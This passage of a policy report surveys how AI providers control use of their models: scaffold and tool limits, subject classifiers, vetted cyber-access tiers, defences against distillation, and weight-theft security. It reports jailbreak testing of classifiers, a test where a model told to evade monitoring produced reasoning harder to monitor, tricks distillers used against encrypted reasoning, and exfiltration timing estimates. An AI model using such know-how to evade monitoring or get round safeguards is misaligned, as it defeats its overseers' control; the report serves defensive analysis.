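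A cap on tokens can restrict a weaker setup more than a stronger one. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same reasoning effort, the stronger harness, the Provider Adapter, used 49% fewer tokens in total. A provider that treated heavy token use as a sign of enhancement would have flagged the weaker harness.

A provider could also restrict reasoning effort, perhaps by reserving the top levels for customers it knows. This would have made a large difference in the Standard harness, where Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum. It would have had almost no effect in the Provider Adapter, where Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none". TNW notes that this is 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. However, the tests are closed puzzle games with fixed rules, and nearly all the adapter scores are close to 100%. Effort might matter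 more on harder, open-ended work.

### Control of built-in tools

When a language model uses a tool, it writes a request in a set format, such as a search query, and another program carries it out. If the provider runs that program, the provider can isolate it, log its activity or switch it off. If the customer runs the program, the provider sees the request and perhaps later the result, but can intervene between the two only by refusing to continue. Ansari found both arrangements on the market. OpenAI offers an isolated workspace where agents can run code, while Anthropic supplies the format for its command-line tool and customers run the tool on their own machines.

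Withholding tools is also less effective when the model can make its own. ARC Prize tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a more elaborate harness where it could run code. For one maze game, the model wrote a program to find routes, others to handle combat and moving guards, and another to check its predictions against what happened. OpenAI could not have removed these programs from a list of approved tools, because they didn't exist until the game began.

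The memory features behind the 99.9% score are easier to control. Customers never see Astra's raw reasoning, so only OpenAI can carry it from one request to the next, and OpenAI could stop doing so for some accounts. But it recommends the feature to all developers, and Astra would do worse on ordinary long tasks without it. Outsiders may also find substitutes. The team behind Strands Agents, an open-source scaffold, claims to have reached 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. This figure is self-reported and deserves some caution. If it is even roughly right, outsiders can build a capable scaffold without the model's provider.

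### Filtering by subject

A provider can instead screen the requests that a customer's system sends, however the system is built. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation. When a classifier detects one of these, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in place of Fable 5, and Anthropic tells the user.

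In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks, though nobody was trying to evade them in those runs. An outside partner sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known tricks for defeating safeguards, and Fable complied with none. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many requests, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such methods completely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. Most of this evidence comes from the company selling the model, but it is more believable because the company disclosed the British result.

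Classifiers of this kind target dangerous subjects and leave general ability alone. More than 95% of Fable sessions involve no intervention, and Anthropic says the model performs about as well in those sessions as the version without safeguards. A scaffold that improves planning will therefore improve Fable too, as long as the work avoids the listed subjects. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 also has a filter that degrades its answers to prompts about building cutting-edge AI.

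Scaffolds split a job into small steps and send each one separately, so each request may look harmless on its own, as individual fine-tuning examples can. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on Fable, Mythos and future models of similar capability for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread across many requests. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions during a task and can stop the task partway. But in tests where the model was told to evade monitoring, OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's, which weakens one of the better sources of evidence about what an agent is doing.

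### Contract terms and closing accounts

Contracts let a provider reach software that it can't inspect. The most detailed terms are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company expanded on 6 October 2026. The programme relaxes the cyber safeguards for approved security professionals. By default they may use this access only on their own organisation's systems and for independent research. A company that wants to serve customers needs separate approval for each service or product:

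- In a managed service, the company's staff use Claude and give the customer finished work that they have reviewed. The customer never prompts the model.
- In a constrained product, customers use defensive software built on Claude but can't direct the model or see its raw output.
- Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for any other product, including one in which customers write their own prompts.

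These rules limit who can reach the less restricted model through somebody else's scaffold, but not how capable that scaffold may be. They also stop a customer from building a second scaffold on top of the first, since that would require control over the model's prompts. Anthropic can remove a company for serving customers without approval, but it has to notice first, and an approved company's traffic may look much the same whether its own staff or an outsider typed the request.

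OpenAI takes a more open approach. On the page for its cyber programme, Daybreak, it invites security companies to build its specialised models into the products they sell. That gets the models to more defenders, but OpenAI then relies more on its partners to check who uses them.

If a customer breaks the rules, the provider can slow, suspend or close the account, steps that Anthropic's usage policy lists in that order. How well this works depends on what records the provider keeps. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, but that some customers can arrange for it to keep none. OpenAI also offers eligible customers this option for Astra. A provider can also switch off a whole model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and its less restricted twin after a government order in June 2026. It later restored both. Closing an account ends the customer's access to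 the model but leaves them with the scaffold, which they can connect to another provider's model or to an open-weight one.

### Releasing one model with different safeguards

A filter that applies the same rules to every customer will block some honest specialists or let some attackers through. A newer practice is to offer the public a restricted version of a model, and offer a less restricted version of the same model to people whose identity and work the provider has checked.

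Anthropic released the same underlying model as Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with different safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. It planned a separate programme for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. In September it did the same with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) calls "two configurations" of one model. At launch only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

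The October expansion of the Cyber Verification Program replaced a single level of access with three:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
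| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None; the US government takes part in the review |

Applicants for the higher tiers must provide more evidence. An in-house team applying for Red Team Access has to document its employer's security programme, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show its skill through certificates, published work or a past report. Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

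OpenAI introduced two tiers of Daybreak in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters around it. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained further for security work and to refuse less. In OpenAI's tests, Sol completed 1.5% of requests about advanced hacking techniques with its normal safeguards and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

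Removing the outer filters raised the completion rate on these requests only from 1.5% to 2.0%, because Sol's own training still led it to refuse. For this kind of work, OpenAI had to change the weights. OpenAI's own test counts how often a model completes a request, so it measures willingness much more than skill. On one benchmark of difficult exploits, ordinary Sol through Daybreak Blue did better than the specialised model.

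A vetted account with few refusals and a good scaffold is probably the most capable hacking system that an outsider can rent, which makes the account worth stealing. In response, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys since 1 September 2026. Anthropic requires organisations with Defense Access to replace the digital keys their software uses at least every seven days, and will stop allowing long-lived keys in December.

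### The cost to legitimate users

OpenAI's announcement includes a sample prompt that asks for a program to get past a computer's password store. A thief could send the same prompt as a tester hired by the computer's owner. The prompt contains no reliable evidence of whether the owner agreed, so even a better classifier couldn't reliably tell the two apart from the text alone. A provider can get some of this information by asking users who they are and who authorised the work, but this vetting can't guarantee that an approved tester will stay within the agreed limits.

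Without vetting, providers that want to be safe have to block much legitimate work. *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026) reports that many cyber defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models in August 2026. OpenAI warns that the checks on Astra can slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, and the public version refuses to write even a demonstration exploit. Anthropic made Fable's classifiers stricter than it would like so that it could release the model sooner, and at launch it sent most biology and chemistry requests to the older model. The figure of less than 5% of sessions is an average over all users, so the share must be far higher for a biology laboratory.

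Vetting shifts some of these burdens but doesn't remove them. Independent researchers can't apply for Red Team Access. A small testing firm without recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and recent evidence of work for a client. Anthropic warns that even approved users may get refusals for permitted work. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months for bodies such as local governments and community banks, which should make access more affordable but not easier to apply for.

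Monitoring across many requests also reduces users' privacy. Ansari argues that a legal duty to monitor queries this way would be more like surveillance of communications than financial reporting, and that it is unsettled whether existing privacy laws would allow enough monitoring for effective enforcement. Anthropic says it logs all human access to the stored data and deletes nearly all of that data after 30 days.

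### Which adversaries these controls stop

Ansari's review is the broadest attempt so far to judge such controls together. It covers twenty, from counting tokens and filtering outputs to cryptographic proof of which model produced an answer. Ansari read the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and rated fifteen "currently deployable", meaning that at least one major provider already sells the underlying technology. A control with this rating may still be easy to defeat.

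Ansari rated each of twenty controls against twelve kinds of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles: the developer of a model, the organisation that deploys it, an ordinary user and someone who modifies it. The results for the user fit the evidence from the companies. Ansari rated thirteen controls adequate against a user with few resources, six against one with moderate resources and three against a state-level user.

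None of the 20 measures is adequate against a state-level deployer, because such a deployer runs the model on its own machines, where the provider's filters, logs and account limits don't exist. Seventeen are inadequate, and three give partial protection: proof that a model ran inside secure hardware, cryptographic signatures on tool calls, and rate limits.

The ratings are informed judgements, not results of attacks. One author made them, and a second rater independently checked seven of the twenty for readiness. The two agreed on five and differed by one point on the other two, with the second rater more cautious both times. Their agreement score was 0.74, where 1 is perfect, but it falls to 0.53 under a stricter way of counting disagreements. The check did not cover how the controls fare against adversaries, so the finding about states rests on Ansari's reasoning. That reasoning is fairly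 hard to dispute when applied to anyone who holds a copy of the weights. A state without a copy must send requests like everyone else, which puts it in the position of Ansari's state-level user, against whom three of the controls still hold.

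## Can a provider stop its model's outputs from being used to train other models?

A provider can make distillation slower and more expensive, but it can't fully prevent it, because customers have to receive answers and can keep them. If a customer builds a dangerous scaffold, the provider can still cut off access to the model inside it. But distillation moves some of the hosted model's ability into a second model, which runs on someone else's computers and may have no safeguards.

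### From answers to a second model

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a project from Shanghai Jiao Tong University that shows the usual steps:

1. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1.
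2. They translated the answers with GPT-4o mini and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages.
3. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on those examples.

The last step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, after which the student model can answer new questions without the teacher model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because it gets repeated use out of one expensive query.

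Besides supplying answers, a teacher model can write problems for the student model to practise on with reinforcement learning, or grade the student's attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes both uses and accuses the Chinese company DeepSeek of using Claude as a grader.

A student model mostly doesn't inherit its teacher's safeguards. A classifier that screens a hosted model's traffic is a separate program, so the student can't acquire it by training on the teacher's answers. The student will learn to refuse harmful requests only if its own developer trains it to. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are therefore unlikely to keep the original's protections. This is plausible, but Anthropic published no tests of such models with the claim, and a student's developer can add its own safeguards.

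### General ability and specific skills

Copying a model's general ability takes a great deal of data and gives an incomplete copy. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the benefits "very jagged" because a laboratory without its own training methods for a skill can gain a lot quickly from another model's data, but gains elsewhere are smaller. Much distillation is routine work, such as using a strong model to clean up existing data. In a memo quoted by ASIS International, the White House claimed only that distilled models appear to perform comparably "on select benchmarks".

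Sources disagree about how much Chinese developers have gained from distillation. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the developers' work disagreed and said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered just as much, but neither they nor the official offered a measurement.

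Teaching a model a single skill may take far less data. In May 2026, Anthropic's lowest tier was capped at 50 requests a minute. At that rate, one account could collect in 100 minutes as many answers as the Shanghai researchers used, if token limits allowed. A provider that looks only for enormous volumes would probably miss collection on this scale.

The skill could also be dangerous. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model on a hosted model's answers can increase its harmful capability, even when the hosted model's safeguards let those answers through as harmless.

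A filter that checks one answer at a time is poorly suited to preventing harmful distillation. It estimates what a reader could do with the text, but the harm comes from the combined effect of many texts on the weights of the student, the model trained on them. A stricter filter doesn't help much, because it would have to block a lot of ordinary technical work. A provider that sells fine-tuning can at least test the finished model, but with distillation it never sees the student. It can only look for patterns across a customer's requests and screen its customers.

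### The 2026 accusations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it made a larger accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two US senators, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of illicitly accessing Claude AI model* (Avcioglu, 2026).

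| Company accused by Anthropic | Exchanges with Claude | What the requests targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and answers to political questions that would pass censorship |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million, from 22 April to 5 June | Software engineering, reasoning and planning of long tasks |

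The Alibaba campaign spread its exchanges across nearly 25,000 accounts, which averaged about 26 a day each, fewer than many ordinary customers send. A limit on each account would have done almost nothing to stop the campaign, despite its size.

Eleven days before Anthropic's first post, OpenAI told the House committee on China in a memo that it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting round its defences, according to Taipei Times (2026). In a passage quoted by The News, OpenAI linked some of the accounts to DeepSeek employees, who it said had disguised their traffic by sending it through other companies' services and had written code to collect outputs automatically. OpenAI gave no count of accounts or exchanges in these statements. The same month, Google said that one campaign had sent over 100,000 requests to Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about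 distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, didn't immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo. In July, Chinese officials defended distillation to their US counterparts as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitment.

In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory that named the same four companies, along with StepFun and Z.AI. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies listed which American models each company had targeted. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them. None of the six companies responded to requests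 for comment, and a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI.

Some of these claims are better supported than others. Reuters found papers in which Chinese researchers, including some at Alibaba, describe training models on OpenAI's outputs, so the evidence for the practice doesn't come only from American companies. But the papers don't show that anyone used fake accounts. The public evidence for that comes from the companies and the US government. Anthropic says it identified those responsible from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, other companies' observations. The advisory lends this some support, although the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' own records. The account and exchange counts come only from Anthropic, and they depend on judgement because the resellers involved mixed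 distillation with unrelated customers' requests.

### Contract terms and account checks

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of outputs to train competing models. Such terms are easy to write and give a provider grounds to close an account. But distillation itself isn't illegal, and AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller ones, so people have long debated when distillation is fraud rather than standard practice (Lichtenberg, 2026).

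A provider's terms also bind only those who accept them. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), foreign developers have been buying logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. These buyers never deal with the provider, so they have no account that it could close.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the accused companies went through resellers. One reseller managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned. Anthropic responded with stricter checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters exploited most often. Honest students and small companies now face more checks too, and they are among the customers least able to produce a long business record.

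### Detecting coordinated traffic

Anthropic looks for patterns across requests and accounts. In the DeepSeek case, different accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. A single request for a careful data analysis with complete reasoning is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts suggest that somebody is building a training set.

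Detection can be quick enough to catch a campaign in progress. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Observing this gave Anthropic useful intelligence, but MiniMax still obtained over 13 million exchanges by the end.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), a newsletter article that relays Anthropic's figures, reports that the company added a two-stage distillation detector in October. Anthropic puts the false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that means 0.1% of accounts, a service with a million honest accounts would wrongly flag up to 1,000 of them. The company cuts the usage limits of suspected distillers in stages before banning them, and charges for some malicious requests even when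 they return nothing useful. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic says these measures have reduced its revenue, required engineering work, and may have disrupted legitimate users.

A company that sees only its own traffic can miss a campaign spread over several services. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore began sharing information about distillation in 2026, as The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports. Anthropic also wants other providers and cloud platforms to adopt similar defences, since distillers will otherwise move to the service with the weakest ones. This seems right, at least for skills that several models share, because distillers can train on the outputs of any strong model.

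### Hiding the reasoning

A model's written reasoning is especially valuable for training because it shows the model being trained how to reach an answer. Providers can withhold it or show only a summary. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning before sending it to developers. Developers can't read it, but they send it back with each new message so that Claude can continue its earlier reasoning.

Some distillers got round the encryption by altering earlier parts of the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the service now returns an error if reasoning comes back with instructions, tools or messages that differ from those that produced it. This rule covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On several slightly older models, it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation among new accounts. On some models,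 Claude also ignores reasoning created by an unrelated account, which makes collected transcripts less useful after a ban.

Zhou reports that Anthropic's October measures cut the reasoning that distillers could extract by 90% to 99%. Nobody outside the company has published a check of that figure.

A rule against distillation also causes problems for honest developers. Many scaffolds shorten old messages to save space or add tools halfway through a task, and both can now cause errors. A developer can let the service drop the affected reasoning, but Claude may then write many more tokens to make up for it. Anthropic prefers that developers use its own compaction feature. This gives Anthropic more control over an important part of other people's scaffolds, since memory features of this kind made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3.

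Even if a provider hides its model's reasoning, customers still see the answers they pay for, and distillers can train on those. Distillers can also ask the model to explain how it might have reached an answer. Anthropic has classifiers to detect such requests, but teachers and programmers often want the same kind of explanation for ordinary reasons.

### Altering the outputs

A provider could also leave the reasoning visible but make it a poor lesson. The best-known method is antidistillation sampling, from *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). A language model normally gives every possible next token a score and picks at random, favouring tokens with high scores. The method changes the score of each token t:

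new score(t) = ordinary score(t) + λ · d(t)

Here d(t) estimates how much training on that token would harm a student model, and λ sets how much weight that estimate gets. The provider can't know which student a distiller will train, so it calculates d(t) with a stand-in, called the proxy student. If two continuations are about equally good for the reader, the model will tend to choose the one that is less useful for training a student. A larger λ gives more protection but pushes the model further from what it would normally write.

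*Antidistillation Sampling* reports that the altered reasoning was significantly less useful for training, while the teacher kept its practical value. A later paper, *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026), is less encouraging about quality. It gives examples in which the final answer is right but the reasoning contains meaningless fragments or switches between languages. A test that marks only final answers would miss this damage. The paper proposes a method that produces cleaner text.

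A distiller can also spot visible damage and discard the bad examples. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) treats the problem as a game between provider and distiller, and alters only a few influential parts of the reasoning so the rest stays coherent and the changes are harder to notice.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises a more basic objection. Its experiments tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths, and the protection didn't hold up once the student model was trained with reinforcement learning. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning rewards correct results, which trains away flaws the student learned from the teacher. The models were very small, with 1.5 billion weights in the teacher and half a billion in the student, so the result may not fully apply to the largest models. But serious developers already use reinforcement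 learning after distillation, so a defence that fails at that stage would mainly stop amateurs.

The method is also less useful to a provider that already hides its model's reasoning. That provider would have to alter the answers themselves, so any loss of quality would directly affect customers.

The September advisory nevertheless recommends a similar measure, in which providers subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to know. A banned customer can at least appeal. Secretly degraded answers could do real harm to someone who relies on the model for medical or engineering work, so covert alteration is hard to defend unless the evidence against an account is very strong.

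### US government measures

Most US action so far has been warnings and unfinished bills. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign actors of "industrial-scale" distillation in a memo (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Uren doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026) that the government's plan would worry Chinese laboratories. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and additions to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. By mid-October, according to Zhou, the government had not added any company to that list over distillation.

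The main bill is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, proposed by Representative Bill Huizenga. It would direct the government to identify entities in China and Russia that improperly extract results from American models, and to consider sanctions against them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it without objection by late July (何, 2026, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*). It was still not law in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. In December, congressional leaders cleared three other China bills, on chips and chipmaking equipment, for the annual defence package (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*).

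Critics of the bill, whose arguments 何 summarises, say it relies too heavily on breaches of a provider's terms of service. These private contracts differ between companies and can change at any time, so a company could in effect rewrite the grounds for a federal sanction. The critics want sanctions to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also want the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each company it names, and to protect safety research and open-source work. These changes are sensible, especially the first, because account fraud is easier to define than improper learning.

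Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reported in October that a newer House bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The bill would impose no penalties. Before writing the standards, the institute would have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the sharing that open models depend on.

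Congress is also considering rules for buyers. Section 1651 of the Senate's proposed defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten Chinese companies, or models substantially derived from them, including by distillation. This would give contractors a reason to check where a model came from. But the section addresses models derived from Chinese ones, so it would not directly stop a Chinese company from distilling an American model.

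## How can weights be protected from theft and unauthorised changes?

A thief who copies a model's weights gets all of its abilities, whereas distillation gives an outsider only some of them. The provider's filters, usage logs and account checks stay on its servers, and the thief can fine-tune away any refusals trained into the model. The provider can't withdraw the stolen copy and may not know it exists.

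A thief needs hardware to run a stolen model. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so just holding it in memory requires 25 processors with 80 gigabytes each. That is too much for most hobbyists, but a company or a well-funded criminal group could rent the machines.

Someone who can change the weights on the provider's own servers could weaken the model's refusals or train in a hidden behaviour without stealing the weights, and every customer would then be using the altered model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) groups such changes with theft because either can remove a model's safeguards.

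### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for weight security comes from RAND, an American research institute. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines five classes of attacker and five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each designed to stop one class. Google uses this scale to recommend how well the whole industry should protect models with particular abilities.

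| Level | Attacker it should stop | Models for which Google recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | None |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who look for easy targets | With extra measures ("SL2+"): models that add severe risk in weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or manipulation |
| SL3 | Organised criminal groups and insiders | Models that have substantially accelerated AI development |
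| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | Models that can fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | None |

The levels draw on estimates of how likely each type of attacker is to succeed with each of 38 methods. RAND (2024) estimates, for example, that an amateur has less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable states have more than an 80% chance. Neither figure was measured, but the gap between them is large enough to matter even if both are quite inaccurate.

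RAND found in 2024 that companies hadn't widely adopted any of its priority measures, although all were feasible within a year. SL5, the highest security level, also requires some measures that aren't feasible yet. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) sets out 262 controls for the middle level. A company could introduce them in six to 12 months.

### Where leading developers stood in 2026

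In its framework, Google recommends security levels but doesn't rate its own security, which it says may often exceed them. SL2+ adds measures such as background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response. Google accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, but still recommends only SL2+ for such a model. It argues that defenders could use AI to respond to a theft and that stronger security would slow innovation. The first argument is weaker if nobody notices the theft, because defenders then have no warning.

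Anthropic applies a set of safeguards called ASL-3 to its stronger models. In its February 2026 risk report, it says these should protect weights against most attackers who don't work for a state. The claim doesn't cover state hackers with new methods of attack or "sophisticated insiders". These insiders include anyone with persistent access to systems that process the weights and anyone who can request temporary access, so the exclusion covers the employees best placed to steal the weights. Until May 2025, according to Anthropic (2026), the standard explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

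According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers with novel methods. RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) covers insiders, so Anthropic's stated protection appears to fall somewhat short of it.

In December 2026, the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, similarly placed both Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3. Reuters couldn't verify this, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said on the record that neither is fully at SL3. Her statement and Anthropic's admissions make the report more credible, but the evidence about OpenAI is still second-hand.

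Rosen says that stronger protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and limiting employees' access, all of which could slow development. A company that does this alone may lose ground to rivals. Google says its recommended security levels will be of limited use unless the whole field adopts them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic now makes a similar argument about some of its own former commitments. The argument has some merit, since a thief can choose the least protected of several comparable models. But if every company waits for the others, all stay vulnerable. Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required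 to".

The incentive to steal weights may also grow as other controls improve. Anthropic's August report points out that theft becomes relatively more attractive when customer checks and defences against distillation make it harder to get a model's abilities in other ways.

### Fewer people, fewer programs and narrower interfaces

RAND's first recommendation is to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems and give fewer people access to them. But in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops.

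Anthropic's February report lists ten controls. A second employee has to approve each request for access to the weights, so taking over one account isn't enough to get in. Only approved devices can log in to systems that hold weights, and only approved software can run on employees' devices. Staff with privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. The system rejects sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, even if the login details are valid. In 2024 Anthropic also planned to use fake weights as bait, since anyone who opens them is probably an intruder.

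Most researchers and programs need only a model's answers, not its weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, therefore recommends that applications reach a model only through a narrow interface, which accepts a few kinds of request and has its own defences against theft. Even a narrow interface leaks a little information about the model. The paper cites work by Carlini and colleagues in which an attacker used ordinary queries to gradually recover approximate weights or details of a model's structure.

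Preventing unauthorised changes requires controlling who can write to the weights as well as who can read them. A developer can require a second person to approve each change and record a cryptographic hash of the approved weights. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight changes, so the server can check it before loading the model. This catches tampering after approval but not earlier corruption of the training data, which is why Google's SL2+ may include a review of that data.

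### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights are much larger than the answers a model produces, so a provider can cap the rate at which data leaves its servers, allowing enough for answers but making the weights slow to copy. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains the advantage: if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that over the network, whatever method they used.

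The time for a full copy is the size of the model divided by the rate. For the 2-terabyte model above, with the thief using the whole allowance:

| Cap on outgoing data | Time for a full copy |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte a second | 33 minutes |
| 100 megabytes a second | 5.6 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 231 days |

The theft would take less time than these figures suggest if the thief could compress the file first, a problem that *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines. If compression made the file four times smaller, copying it at 1 megabyte a second would take just under six days. The cap also has to cover every site that holds the weights, which is another reason to keep few copies.

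Answers to honest customers also count towards the limit on outgoing data. If each token is four bytes of text and each customer receives 50 tokens a second, a cap of 1 megabyte a second serves 5,000 customers at once, far too few for a popular product. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests partly solving this by compressing the answers, since text is generally easier to compress than weights. If the provider could compress answers tenfold, 5,000 customers would need only 100 kilobytes a second, and an uncompressed copy of the weights would take 231 days to send at that rate. The paper also suggests a stricter design for the most capable models, in which they would only answer short questions from a weaker model, and the weaker model would write the full text for the customer.

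*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for hardware to enforce the cap, so that it holds even if an intruder goes undetected. It also suggests removing the model's private reasoning from answers before they leave, and placing systems that exchange a lot of data with the model inside the same protected zone. These measures aim to make theft take too long to be useful. Anthropic says only that its own limits make theft "more time-consuming and detectable". A 23-day delay helps only if the company notices the theft before it is complete.

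A provider can also require each outgoing message to match an incoming request, as *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends. An infected server then can't start sending data on its own. A thief with a customer account could still send the requests, so the paper combines this rule with identity checks and traffic monitoring. These limits don't stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building on a storage device.

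### Encrypted weights on a customer's own machines

Some customers, such as banks and government agencies, don't want to send confidential data to an outside provider. To serve them without publishing the weights, a developer can deliver an encrypted copy that runs on their machines without their staff being able to read it.

Ordinary encryption protects weights stored on a disk or sent over a network, but a processor normally has to decrypt them into memory before using them, and whoever controls the machine can read that memory. Confidential computing encrypts the data in memory too, with keys that stay inside the chip. RAND recommended it in 2024 for developers' own servers, where it reduces the number of people and programs that can read the weights.

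For delivery to a customer, the developer also needs attestation, which is hardware proof of which software is running. A typical system works as follows:

1. The developer sends the encrypted weights to the customer but keeps the decryption key.
2. The customer's machine starts a program approved by the developer, and the hardware computes a hash of that program.
3. The processor signs the hash with a secret key tied to the chip.
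4. The developer's server checks the signature and compares the hash with its list of approved programs.
5. If both are valid, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only the approved program can use.

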